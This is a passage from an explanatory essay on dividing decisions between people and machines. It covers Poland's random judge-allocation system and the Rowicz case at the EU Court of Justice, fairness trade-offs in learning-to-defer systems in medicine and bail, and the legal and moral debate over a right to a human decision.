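where $w$ is the weight of the case, $d$ is the number of working days the judge has been away, counted over at most the past year, and $s$ is her share of a full caseload. A case of weight 1 adds 1 to the load of a full-time judge with no absences. It adds 2 for a judge on half a caseload, and 2.66 if she has also been away for 63 days. Her load rises faster, so she enters fewer draws and gets fewer cases.

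Balancing the workload makes the draw less random. In a division of 17 judges, 13 usually have no chance of getting a particular case, and someone who could see the loads would know which 13. The judges in the draw don't always have equal odds either. A judge building up a new docket can take two or three of the four places. Where only two judges are available, the one with the lighter load gets extra places.

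For a panel of three, the program draws only the reporting judge. The other two come from a preset trio that includes her. If she belongs to several trios, the program chooses the one with the fewest of her cases. If no trio is free of conflicts, the head of the division names the other two judges.

### Suspicions and the fight for disclosure

The Moje Państwo Foundation recounts Polish media reports that SLPS assigned the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person. With so many cases, some people will draw the same judge repeatedly even in a fair lottery. Only a full record of the draws could show whether this happens more often than expected by chance, and the foundation also went to court for that record.

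Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the system on other grounds. Mazur, in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, quotes its finding that missing and unfinished functions had kept the project from achieving "random and even allocation of cases" by the end of the audit. The finding describes a badly run software project, but it doesn't show that anyone rigged a draw.

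The foundation had asked for the algorithm in 2017, while the ministry was still testing SLPS. A lower court ruled in 2018 that the algorithm was not public information. The Supreme Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2021, reasoning that the steps for assigning a case to a particular judge are public information even when a computer carries them out. The ministry's regulation gave the principles behind SLPS but did not explain how the program worked.

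The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams describing the algorithm, the steps the program is supposed to follow. The source code, which programmers wrote to make a computer follow those steps, may contain mistakes or additions that the description leaves out. Mazur notes that the court did not decide whether the source code is public information, because the foundation did not raise the question in its case.

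Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the document for the foundation, thought that a programmer could write a working version from it. He argued that even the source code would not justify full trust, because the ministry's computer might run an altered copy or someone might repeat a draw until it produced the name they wanted. He also wanted to know who controlled the slider that removes a judge from the draw.

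He suggested making the inputs public, including the list of judges and their shares of the caseload, and taking the random number from a source the ministry doesn't control, such as that day's national lottery result. If the ministry published the inputs before the lottery numbers came out, anyone could check the draw by recalculating it. This would be a stronger safeguard than publishing the code, and would probably cost little. A court could still remove a judge from the list beforehand, but the removal would be visible.

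*Digitalising Justice* (Wachowiec and Kalisz, 2025), a study for the EU's rights agency, found similar doubts among people who deal with the system. The judges interviewed valued SLPS but complained of uneven workloads in small courts. Lawyers were sceptical because they couldn't verify the draws, and an independent IT expert said limited access to bulk data prevented public scrutiny.

### The ordinance of autumn 2025

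In September 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the rules for forming panels of three. In a recording reported in 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he said that the program would still draw the reporting judge. The head of the division would select the other two under a procedure set by the court's president and reviewed by its college, an administrative body. Some coverage, such as wPolityce's *Rzecznik TSUE uznał losowy przydział spraw sędziom za poprawny*, says that he abolished random assignment, which misdescribes what he announced. A year later SLPS was still drawing reporting judges, as RMF24's *Neo-sędziowie wyłączeni ze sprawy Marcina Romanowskiego* (2026) shows.

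Żurek argued that drawing whole panels had put the same judge on many of them, so judges ran between hearings and cases dragged on. He also repeated a claim he attributed to IT specialists, that one person at the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case. His account of the old system is hard to reconcile with the ministry's documentation, in which the other two judges come from existing trios. Both accounts can be right only if the trios had been formed by lot.

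Critics of the ordinance still have a point, because on a three-judge panel the two judges chosen by the head of the division can outvote the reporting judge, who is chosen by lot. The head of the division has little real choice if the rules set by each court's president put the other judges on panels in a fixed rotation, but a lot if those rules allow him to consider who would be "suitable".

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal took up the ordinance in November 2025, after the National Council of the Judiciary and others challenged it. The Tribunal's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules of* (2025) describes the change as "a departure from the statutory mechanism" of the draw, and wPolityce reports that the Tribunal found it contrary to statute and the constitution. Yet the Tribunal's own president, rather than a lottery, decided which judges heard which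 cases and passed some judges over, according to OKO.press' *TK zmienia zasady wprowadzone przez PiS* (2026).

### The Rowicz case

A dispute over 100 cases brought SLPS before the EU Court of Justice. A judge at Warsaw's regional court had moved to another division. The court's college released her from those cases at her request, without giving reasons, and the cases went back into the draw. Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE* reports that 17 judges took part and that 56 cases went to one judge, Aneta Łazarska. She asked the court's president to spread the cases evenly, and he refused.

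By the ministry's description, if all 17 judges were available for every draw and none had extra places, four of them would have entered each one. Even a judge who was always among those four would expect about 25 cases, and her chance of getting 56 would be practically zero. A judge with the setting for building up a docket would have a chance of one-half to three-quarters of being picked in each draw, so 56 would not be surprising. A fault could also explain the result, as could differences between the 2025 rules and the version that ran the draw. An outsider would need that day's settings to tell which explanation is right, which supports Żankowski's view that the inputs matter as much as the algorithm.

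Łazarska asked the EU court whether a bench formed in this way is an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The case is C-159/25, and "Rowicz" is an invented name. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025) lists six circumstances that she thought relevant:

1. The college had released the first judge arbitrarily, without the grounds that Polish law requires.
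2. A government minister had developed the program that chose the new judge, and had written the rules it follows.
3. Nobody outside could see the source code, verify how the program worked or judge how easily someone could manipulate it.
4. The program gave judges unequal workloads, which delayed some people's cases and so discriminated against them.
5. An unlawfully formed bench would make the proceedings invalid and leave the parties without effective protection.
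6. The judge had no way to challenge the assignment before an independent court.

In March 2026 Dean Spielmann, an advocate general who advises the Court, proposed an answer that was mostly favourable to SLPS. He accepted random assignment if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and outside interference. He considered the published algorithm and the reports of each draw transparent enough, even though the source code was unpublished. He also thought the judge did not need her own right of appeal, as long as the parties or the court hearing the case could have the assignment reviewed.

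He objected to the release of the first judge. He proposed that EU law forbids rules that let a college take cases from a judge without set criteria or reasons, even if she agrees, since her agreement may result from pressure or collusion. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* similarly argues that a lottery held after an irregular removal makes the irregularity look like chance. If a favoured judge has a one-in-four chance in each draw, someone who can undo three unwanted results gets up to four draws and a 68% chance of getting that judge, even if every draw is honest.

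The Court ruled on 15 October 2026 on cases that were reassigned by computerised lottery after the first judge was released from them at her own request. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the new bench is an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law, even if the new judge cannot challenge the reassignment. The Court added that SLPS should operate on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Because the first judge had asked to give up her cases, the ruling offers less support to a court that takes cases from a judge against her will.

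### Sending each case to the best judge

Alves and colleagues used fraud analysts to test methods for sharing cases among several experts. In a court, these methods would replace the lottery with a prediction, sending each case to the judge most likely to decide it correctly, as far as workloads allowed. Courts have no equivalent of a biopsy to show which decisions were correct, so they would need a substitute measure, and each of the obvious ones changes what counts as a good judge.

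A court could count a judge's decision as wrong if a higher court overturned it. But many losing parties don't appeal, and the measure would reward judges for guessing what their superiors think. Measuring agreement with other judges would penalise anyone who noticed a mistake that the rest were making. In bail cases, the court could check whether released defendants came back, but somebody would have to decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed hearing.

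The choice of judge alone could determine who goes free. Imagine two judges and 100 similar defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released. Neither judge can tell which 20, but judge A releases 50% of all defendants and judge B releases 80%.

| If one judge decided all 100 cases | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 80 |
| Missed hearings | 10 | 16 |
| Needlessly jailed | 40 | 16 |
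| Total cost if a missed hearing counts 3 times as much as a needless detention | 70 | 64 |
| Total cost if it counts 5 times as much | 90 | 96 |

With a weight of 3, judge B looks better and gets all the cases, so 80 of every 100 people go home. With a weight of 5, judge A gets them and 50 go home. An official who raised the weight from 3 to 5 would therefore jail 30 more people in every 100 without changing the law or how either judge decides. Neither judge is more skilled than the other, so the rule would select judges for severity while appearing to select them for skill. Kentucky's threshold also affects who goes free, but it applies the same published rule to everyone, and no one has to guess why a particular judge got the case.

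Matching by skill would also give judges who wanted to get or keep important cases a reason to decide in whatever way raised their scores. American judges followed recommendations to detain more often before an election, which suggests that judges do respond to such incentives.

The best argument for matching is that a lottery is unfair too. In the example, a defendant's liberty depends on whether the lottery assigns him judge A or judge B. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most defendants drew a judge who did worse than the risk score. If matching by performance is defensible in any court, it is probably defensible there, because judges in that city are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes a correct decision easier to define.

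Even so, a lottery has one advantage over an assignment rule, because nobody can use it to choose the judge for a particular defendant. A court can reduce the differences between judges through guidelines, training and appeals while still assigning cases by lottery. It also needs the lottery to measure those differences, because judges' results are comparable only if the judges get similar cases. If the court matched cases to judges by skill, nobody could tell after a few years whether its ranking of the judges had been right.

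### Patients and litigants

Few people would object when a hospital sends a patient with a difficult melanoma to the surgeon with the best melanoma results, because the patient and the surgeon want the same thing. In court, the two sides want opposite things, so a judge who suits one may be bad for the other. Litigants also have to accept their judge unless there is a legal reason to remove her, while patients can usually refuse a doctor or seek a second opinion.

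The contrast between hospitals and courts is not that sharp. A hospital also has to choose how to weigh a missed cancer against an unneeded biopsy, and that choice affects which doctor looks best. Both sides in a complicated fraud trial would benefit from a judge who can read accounts, if both want a correct verdict. Courts also already match cases to judges by subject. Poland's lottery, SLPS, runs separate draws for each division and category, so a judge who hears only criminal cases isn't assigned a dispute over a will.

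The objection therefore applies to choosing a judge by predicting how she will decide a particular case. Matching by subject is much safer because a court can fix the categories before the case exists, and knowing that a judge understands company accounts does little to help anyone predict which side she will favour.

### A lottery among specialists

A court could extend this by setting up specialist panels and drawing a judge at random from the right one. Judges would qualify through published criteria, such as training or years of experience with a type of case. A complicated fraud case would then go to a judge who understands fraud, but nobody could choose which judge. This seems the best compromise, though it moves the power of selection to whoever defines the panels.

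In October 2026, Marcin Romanowski, a former deputy justice minister and a suspect in a criminal case, was in a dispute over a safe-conduct order, and both his lawyer and the prosecutor appealed. One section of the appeal court's criminal division normally hears such complaints. RMF24 reports that it consisted entirely of "neo-judges", as judges appointed through a judicial council whose independence is in dispute are usually called. The court's college had barred that section from cases about lifting detention. The prosecutor's appeal touched on detention, so the case went to a draw among the division's other judges. The court was following its rules, and the draw may have been fair, but the boundary between the sections had already determined which group of judges could be drawn.

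Panels also need to be large enough, because under the SLPS rules, when a panel has three or four specialists, the draw normally includes only two of them. Small courts could share a panel with neighbouring courts, but this would mean longer journeys or more remote hearings.

Another compromise is to allow exceptions to a fixed rule but require reasons for each. On 4 December 2026, judges at the Constitutional Tribunal adopted alphabetical assignment, according to TVN24's *Zgromadzenie sędziów w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym przyjęło uchwałę. Dotyczy przydziału spraw*. The Tribunal had a backlog of 1,171 cases and a bitter dispute over who was entitled to run the court. The new rule lets the person in charge depart from alphabetical order and choose a reporting judge because of a case's subject, but only exceptionally and with specific reasons each time. The risk is that politically important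 cases are also the easiest to describe as special. Written reasons at least let outsiders count the exceptions and see who benefited.

On a panel of three, a court could draw two judges by lot and appoint one specialist. The specialist could explain the accounts or the medical evidence to the others, who could still outvote her. Żurek's ordinance instead has one judge drawn by lot and two selected.

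## Who is sent to the machine, and who bears its errors

A deferral system can make fewer errors overall and still make more errors for some of the people it serves. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority that was rare in the program's training data. A clinician who reads every scan errs on 10% in both groups. The hospital then lets the program decide whenever its confidence passes a cut-off, which happens for three-quarters of each group.

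| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the clinician reads every scan | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Program's errors on the scans it keeps | 24 of 600 (4%) | 24 of 150 (16%) | 48 of 750 (6.4%) |
| Clinician's errors on the deferred scans | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
| Errors with deferral | 44 (5.5%) | 29 (14.5%) | 73 (7.3%) |

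Total errors fall from 100 to 73 and the clinician reads three-quarters fewer scans, but the minority's error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. An auditor who compared only deferral rates would miss this increase, because the rate is 25% in both groups. Pooled error rates would also hide it, because the program errs on 6.4% of the scans it keeps, compared with 10% for the clinician.

If the rule could distinguish the groups, it would send all of the minority group's scans to the clinician. Total errors would then fall to 64, but she would have to read 400 scans instead of 250. Accuracy and fairness conflict here only if she doesn't have time to read the extra scans.

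*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in real data. The study used five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays to test programs that abstain when their confidence is low. As the programs abstained more, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets. In a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 65% to 75%, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

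In one dataset of chest X-rays, the program had to find fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a program can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give every answer a margin, which equals the program's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a cut-off of $\tau$, the program gives a right answer where the margin is above $\tau$ and a wrong one where it is below $-\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of a group's margins below $\tau$, the program's accuracy on the cases it answers is

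$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

For symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition, as bell curves do, a higher cut-off raises accuracy if the program was right on at least half of the group's cases to begin with. If it was right on fewer than half, a higher cut-off lowers accuracy, because the answers that remain are mostly confident mistakes.

In these experiments, nobody decided the cases on which the program abstained, so the results measure the program's errors and not those of a whole deferral system. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) likewise found that abstaining reduced the error rate but unpredictably made outcomes either more or less balanced between groups, much as abstaining at random would.

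### When the human is biased

The people who receive the deferred cases may be unfair too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, an early version of the paper that introduced learning to defer, argued that a program should defer less on a group if the human is biased against it, even when the program is unsure. Their method adds a fairness penalty to the system's loss. The penalty is a chosen weight times

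$$D=\tfrac12\big(|FPR_0-FPR_1|+|FNR_0-FNR_1|\big),$$

where $FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates of the whole system in groups 0 and 1. A larger weight gives up more accuracy to bring the groups' error rates together.

The experiments used two sets of records. One came from ProPublica, a news organisation that had investigated a risk score called COMPAS. The task was to predict reoffending, and the two groups were Black and non-Black defendants. The other, Heritage Health, came from health insurance. The task was to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses, and the groups were patients under and over 70. Both experiments used a second neural network in place of a real judge or doctor, and gave it one fact that the program did not have. This second network erred on 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the program alone.

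Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision-maker.

- **Accurate but indifferent to fairness.** Learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning, which takes no account of the human's errors.
- **Highly biased.** They trained this network to widen the gap between the groups. The system deferred to it less often, and at different rates for the two groups, which counteracted some of the bias.
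- **Inconsistent.** They reversed this network's answers 30% of the time for younger defendants and for male patients. It was now less accurate than the program, but the two together still beat either alone, because the system deferred mostly on the people it judged reliably. Accuracy for the worst-served subgroup rose along with total accuracy.

The experiments support the argument, but under very favourable conditions. For defendants, the simulated judge was also told whether the person went on to commit a violent crime, which is part of the outcome being predicted and which no real judge can know. The system also had the simulated judge's answer and the true outcome for every training case. Real courts have selective labels, so they can't easily tell a judge who is prejudiced against a group from one who knows something the program doesn't.

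If judges are biased against a group, the method takes away its members' access to a judge, while everyone else keeps it. A court with good evidence of such bias should probably deal with the judges first.

### Uncertainty and under-represented groups

A program trained on few people like a given patient should make less confident predictions about her. A confidence cut-off will then send people from under-represented groups to a human more often, even if the program never uses their group membership. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants from historically excluded groups, whose credit records are often thin.

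The effect varies between groups and tasks. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined programs that predict how school pupils will answer questions. The programs' abstention rates were 19–22% for every gender category but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the minority was under-represented but got no extra human review, because the program's confidence was too high on the minority's scans. Whether extra review happens depends on calibration. A program is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It can be calibrated across all patients but not within a group. If the program in the example reported 93.6% confidence on every scan it kept, its confidence would match its overall accuracy, but it would be right on 96% of the majority's scans and only 84% of the minority's.

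Human review protects an under-represented group if the reviewer is more accurate than the program on the group's cases and can decide them soon enough. It harms the group if the reviewer is less accurate, perhaps because of inexperience or prejudice, or if the wait does more harm than a more accurate decision would prevent.

### The law on unequal uncertainty

Sargeant and colleagues analyse two designs under British law. In both, a person decides every case with advice from a program, so neither is deferral in the strict sense. When a prediction is too uncertain, "selective abstention" hides it from that person, while "selective friction" shows it with a yellow warning flag. The paper's two cases, a lender and a judge with a reoffending score, are hypothetical.

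The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty cut-off is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough stand-in for group membership. A claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible. The claimant would have to show that a cut-off applied to everyone puts her group at a particular disadvantage, for instance because more of its members go through a slower and less consistent process.

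The organisation could defend the cut-off as a proportionate way to reduce errors. It would need evidence that unaided people make fewer errors on the uncertain cases, and it would have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the program or using separate cut-offs for each group. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the yellow flag because it puts everyone through the same process and loses no information. They don't claim it leads to better decisions. A judge might treat a flag on a favourable prediction as a reason to impose a harsher sentence.

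Their evidence on how people respond is thin. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang to show that most "lender overrides" are no better than chance, but that study was about bail judges. The yellow flag also requires a person in every case, so it can't replace deferral in a hospital short of dermatologists. The hospital could still show the flagged prediction to the dermatologist who receives a deferred case.

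Under deferral, patients whose cases the program decides alone could argue that it is less accurate for people like them, and patients who wait for a specialist could object to the delay.

Public bodies, including NHS trusts, also have a duty to consider equality before they buy or use such a program. In a 2020 case about face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body should at least ask the supplier about calibration within each group.

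In data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest them. These safeguards aren't required if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A company might therefore add a human reviewer to avoid providing them, and that reviewer's prejudices could then affect the decision.

### How the deferred cases affect the reviewer

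Deferral changes the mix of cases that people see, which can affect their accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training cases showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. This seems good for patients, because more of those who are ill reach a doctor.

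The researchers then asked 226 people, recruited online, to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. People correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies in the 10% group, 72% in the 50% group and 62% in the 90% group. Results for non-smooth galaxies followed the same pattern, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most.

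Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" they began to doubt themselves and switched answers when they shouldn't have. In the uneven groups, switches after longer runs were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who got no feedback. Earlier studies of airport security and breast screening found the opposite error, with trained staff missing targets because those targets were rare. If radiologists do the same, a pile with more cancers could make them better at finding cancer.

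The study is about kinds of image, not groups of people, but it matters for fairness because a group's error rate after deferral depends partly on which other cases are deferred. The effect may not appear everywhere, since Kentucky's judges set much the same bail after automatic release removed the low-risk cases.

### Benefit, delay or scrutiny

These figures don't show whether human review benefits the person whose case is reviewed. Suppose a rule defers 30% of one group and 50% of another to a human. In a skin cancer clinic, the second group gets more attention from dermatologists. That is a benefit if the program is less reliable for that group, which is the reasoning behind the second read for patients with darker skin. In a system like Kentucky's, where the alternative is automatic release, the second group spends more time in jail waiting for a judge, who may then set bail that its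 members can't pay.

The difference comes from what happens to people whose cases the machine decides alone. A patient wants the right answer, because an immediate discharge is the worst outcome for her if she has cancer. A defendant wants to go home whether or not he will return to court, and when the machine decides alone, it always releases him. If a court let a program detain people, a hearing before a judge would protect defendants, and they would want more deferral.

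Human review also means longer waits and some unneeded biopsies for patients. A defendant can sometimes gain from a hearing, for example if the judge spots an error in his record. But review generally helps patients despite the delay, while it mainly subjects jailed defendants to more scrutiny.

It follows that equal deferral rates are a poor goal for the clinic. What it should equalise first is the chance that a patient with cancer goes home without a diagnosis:

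$$P(\text{sent home}\mid\text{cancer},\ \text{group}).$$

For bail, the main quantity is the chance that someone stays in jail who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble:

$$P(\text{jailed}\mid\text{would have behaved well},\ \text{group}).$$

Courts cannot observe this quantity because of selective labels, but they can measure what share of each group has to wait for a judge and how many hours they wait. The deferral rate is therefore worth monitoring in a jail, where being deferred is itself a burden, even though it is not very informative in a clinic.

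A court also has to consider people other than defendants, because when it wrongly releases someone dangerous, the victim bears the error. The harm can still fall unequally on different groups of the public when wrongful release rates are equal across groups of defendants. To check for this, a court would need to record who the victims were.

Madras and colleagues cite proofs that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, a score cannot, except in trivial cases, be calibrated within each group and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Someone therefore has to choose which error matters most, and the choice should differ between a clinic and a court.

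### What the remedies cost

A hospital can write a limit on the gap between groups into the deferral rule. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best possible rule under such limits, which can also include a cap on the experts' workload. On the COMPAS records and an income dataset, its method kept to the limits better than the alternatives tested. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) sets a deferral rate for each group and requires the program to give positive answers equally often in every group. This avoids the usual loss of accuracy, but people must handle more cases.

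That guarantee covers only the cases the program answers, so it doesn't correct for a biased judge who receives the rest. Equal rates of positive answers would also be the wrong target for skin cancer, which is much rarer in people with dark skin. Limiting the gap in error rates instead can make one group worse off without helping anyone. In the example at the start of this section, if the clinician's 10% error rate is the best anyone can do for the minority, the only way to equalise the groups is to raise the majority's rate from 5.5% to 10%, which adds 36 errors. It would be better to cap each group's error rate.

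Rules with separate cut-offs also require knowing each person's group, and they can treat two people with identical scans differently if they belong to different groups. They also raise a privacy problem. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of deferral could reveal demographic information, for instance about loan applicants.

Another remedy is to use several experts with different strengths and biases. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a system to choose among them, and report that it improved both accuracy and fairness in content moderation. But the experts were simulated, and a real organisation may lack the records to measure each expert's bias against each group. Even the answers treated as correct often come from the same experts. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop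 Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) addresses this by using some prior information about which expert suits which case, but someone has to supply that information. In a court, choosing a judge this way would also mean no longer assigning cases at random.

A system can also route cases without using group membership. If group membership is never used, even in training, the result may be the one shown in the table at the start of this section. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, use it only in training. They train a separate model for each group, and then a "gate" that assigns each new image to one of the models, a clinician, or a combination. Their system scored 97.2 out of 100 for skin lesions and 89.7 for mammograms on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises gaps between groups,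 averaged over all deferral rates. Their version of the method of Madras and colleagues scored 93.6 and 88.6.

In one test on skin lesions, the gate partly inferred the patient's sex from the image. About seven in ten of the images it gave to a model went to the model for the patient's own sex. The method also needs group labels for the training data, which many hospitals don't have. The clinicians were again simulated, with errors that fell at random within each dataset or age group, so the study can't show what happens when real doctors find some patients harder to diagnose.

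The simplest remedy is extra human review for the group that the program serves badly. In the example, sending the clinician the minority's other 150 scans would prevent nine errors, or one for every 17 extra readings. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed melanomas, but her workload would rise by 60%, and other patients might wait longer. The extra review would prevent no errors if she were as inaccurate on those scans as the program, so the hospital should measure her accuracy on the group before relying on her.

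Extra review of the same kind would be a mistake in a system like Kentucky's, because more members of the badly served group would have to wait in jail for it. A court could instead give a second official a few hours to check the defendants who narrowly missed automatic release. The official could release them but could not detain anyone.

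## Is a person wronged by being sent to a machine?

The argument for dividing cases between a program and people starts with those harmed when this isn't done. In Kentucky, defendants on minor charges spent less time in jail once court staff could release them without a judge. In English dermatology, patients with melanoma wait in a queue made up mostly of people with harmless moles. If dividing cases catches more cancers or frees more people who would have returned for their court dates, a hospital or court that refuses to do it on principle has to justify to these patients and defendants the extra month of waiting or day in jail.

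The argument depends on several premises.

- **The alternative is the decision people would really get.** For a skin patient, that may be a specialist in five weeks' time. For a defendant, it may be a judge who decides within minutes over the phone.
- **The measure of error is fair.** It counts both kinds of error, including those in cases that no person reviewed, and gives them weights that the people affected could accept. A court that counts missed hearings but not needless detention fails this condition, and so does a company that counts only the missed cancers it hears about.
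- **The time saved goes to people who need it.** NICE was unsure whether DERM frees any time overall.
- **Nothing simpler would do as well.** Text reminders, for example, also bring defendants back to court.

Even if all this holds, some people lose. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, leaving the clinician only the hard ones cut the total from 66 errors to 54. If she and the machine make their mistakes independently, the change spares about 24 of the 600 people with easy scans an error she would have made, but exposes about 12 others of them to an error she would have avoided. One of those 12 might say that the hospital sacrificed him for the others. The hospital has a good answer, because the rule raised nobody's risk when it was chosen. It cut the chance of an error from 4% to 2% for patients with easy scans and left everyone else's unchanged. The hospital can't give this answer if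 the machine is less accurate for some group, because members of that group know beforehand that they are more likely to lose.

A person can be wronged without being harmed. If a judge decided cases by tossing a coin, a defendant who deserved to lose, and did, would still have grounds for complaint. Most moral objections to machine decisions concern wrongs of this kind. The same objections may also count against checklists, fixed fines, and hurried doctors and judges.

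### A right to a human decision

Some people think we are entitled to have a person decide important matters about us, even if a machine would decide them better. European data protection law contains a version of this right, but the moral claim needs its own defence. The claim is also hard to state, because people choose a program's data and cut-offs, so every machine decision involves human judgment at some point. The right must therefore mean that a person judges the case after the program has classified it, as Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision*.

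Huq, a law professor in Chicago, thinks such review would often do harm. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. His other main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This example is weaker than the studies, because a judge who departs from a guideline may be right to do so. Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed.

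Huq also denies that every mistaken decision wrongs somebody. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is less than certainty, so they knowingly accept that some convictions will be mistaken. On this view, a person whom a machine misjudges should ask whether the system was flawed, and she is owed a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and predicts that the public may one day demand decisions by AI.

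If "well-calibrated" has its technical meaning, Huq's substitute right is too weak. A program that assigned every urgent skin patient a 6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated if 6% of them had cancer, but it would be useless. The right would also have to require that the program distinguish between people about as well as the available evidence allows.

Huq's opponents, such as Kaminski and Urban (2021) in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals need a right to contest decisions in addition to fixes to the system. The case of Catherine Taylor, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, shows why. Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

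Huq replies that people with bad claims will appeal too, and that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim. Suppose a program refuses 100 applicants, ten of them wrongly, and all 100 appeal. A reviewer corrects eight of the ten mistakes but also accepts 13 of the 90 people who were rightly refused. The two uncorrected mistakes and the 13 new ones make 15 errors, up from 10 before the appeals.

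The reviewer did more good than harm if wrongly refusing someone is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly accepting someone. When the number of homes is fixed, the two errors may be nearly equally bad, since each person wrongly accepted takes a home from somebody who needs it. Huq's argument is strong in that case. It is weaker for jail, because many people think a needless detention is several times worse than a missed hearing. They could reasonably want human review even if it raises the total number of errors, provided it frees enough people.

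None of this requires a person to decide every case from the start. An automatic fine for a late tax return involves no human judgment, and most people accept it as long as they can appeal. A right to have a person reconsider the case would allow such fines, which a strict right to a human decision would forbid.

### Being heard and given reasons

A defendant may want to speak even if nothing he says will change the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite two legal philosophers who thought the chance to speak was central to law. Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

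Huq doubts that a human hearing is always more respectful. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may discuss a person's failings in public and rank him in minutes, perhaps after taking a dislike to him. Some people would prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. This is a fair criticism of many real hearings, including bail hearings that last only a few minutes.

But bad hearings are a reason to improve hearings, and they don't show that people have no claim to one. Huq comes close to admitting this when he discusses T.R.S. Allan, who argued that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance partly because it lets them answer for themselves as equals. Huq says he doesn't find the idea compelling but isn't sure he has a complete response to it. If Allan is right, the accuracy of the program or the judge is irrelevant, and a judge who decides before the defendant speaks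 also fails him.

The demand for reasons is different because people can use reasons to challenge a decision. A defendant who knows that two missed court dates counted against him can show that one of them belonged to somebody with the same name. Huq replies that public officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a program's reasons already exist in its designers' choices. But the defendant needs the reason that applied to him, which the second reply doesn't address.

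By this standard, some machines do better than people. Staff can tell a defendant exactly how many points each fact added to his score on the PSA, the checklist used in Kentucky, whereas a judge may be unable to say why she distrusted him. A neural network that classifies a mole produces no such list. The demand for reasons therefore favours simple checklists over complex programs and over judges who do not explain their decisions.

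A human signature doesn't guarantee that a person has reasoned about the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft, then sign it if she agreed or revise it if she didn't. The state agency would investigate any discrepancy. A referee who has five minutes and knows that disagreeing will start an investigation has good reason to sign. The claimant would receive a signed decision with reasons, but it might be no more a human decision than the one a DERM patient receives.

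### How fair people think machines are

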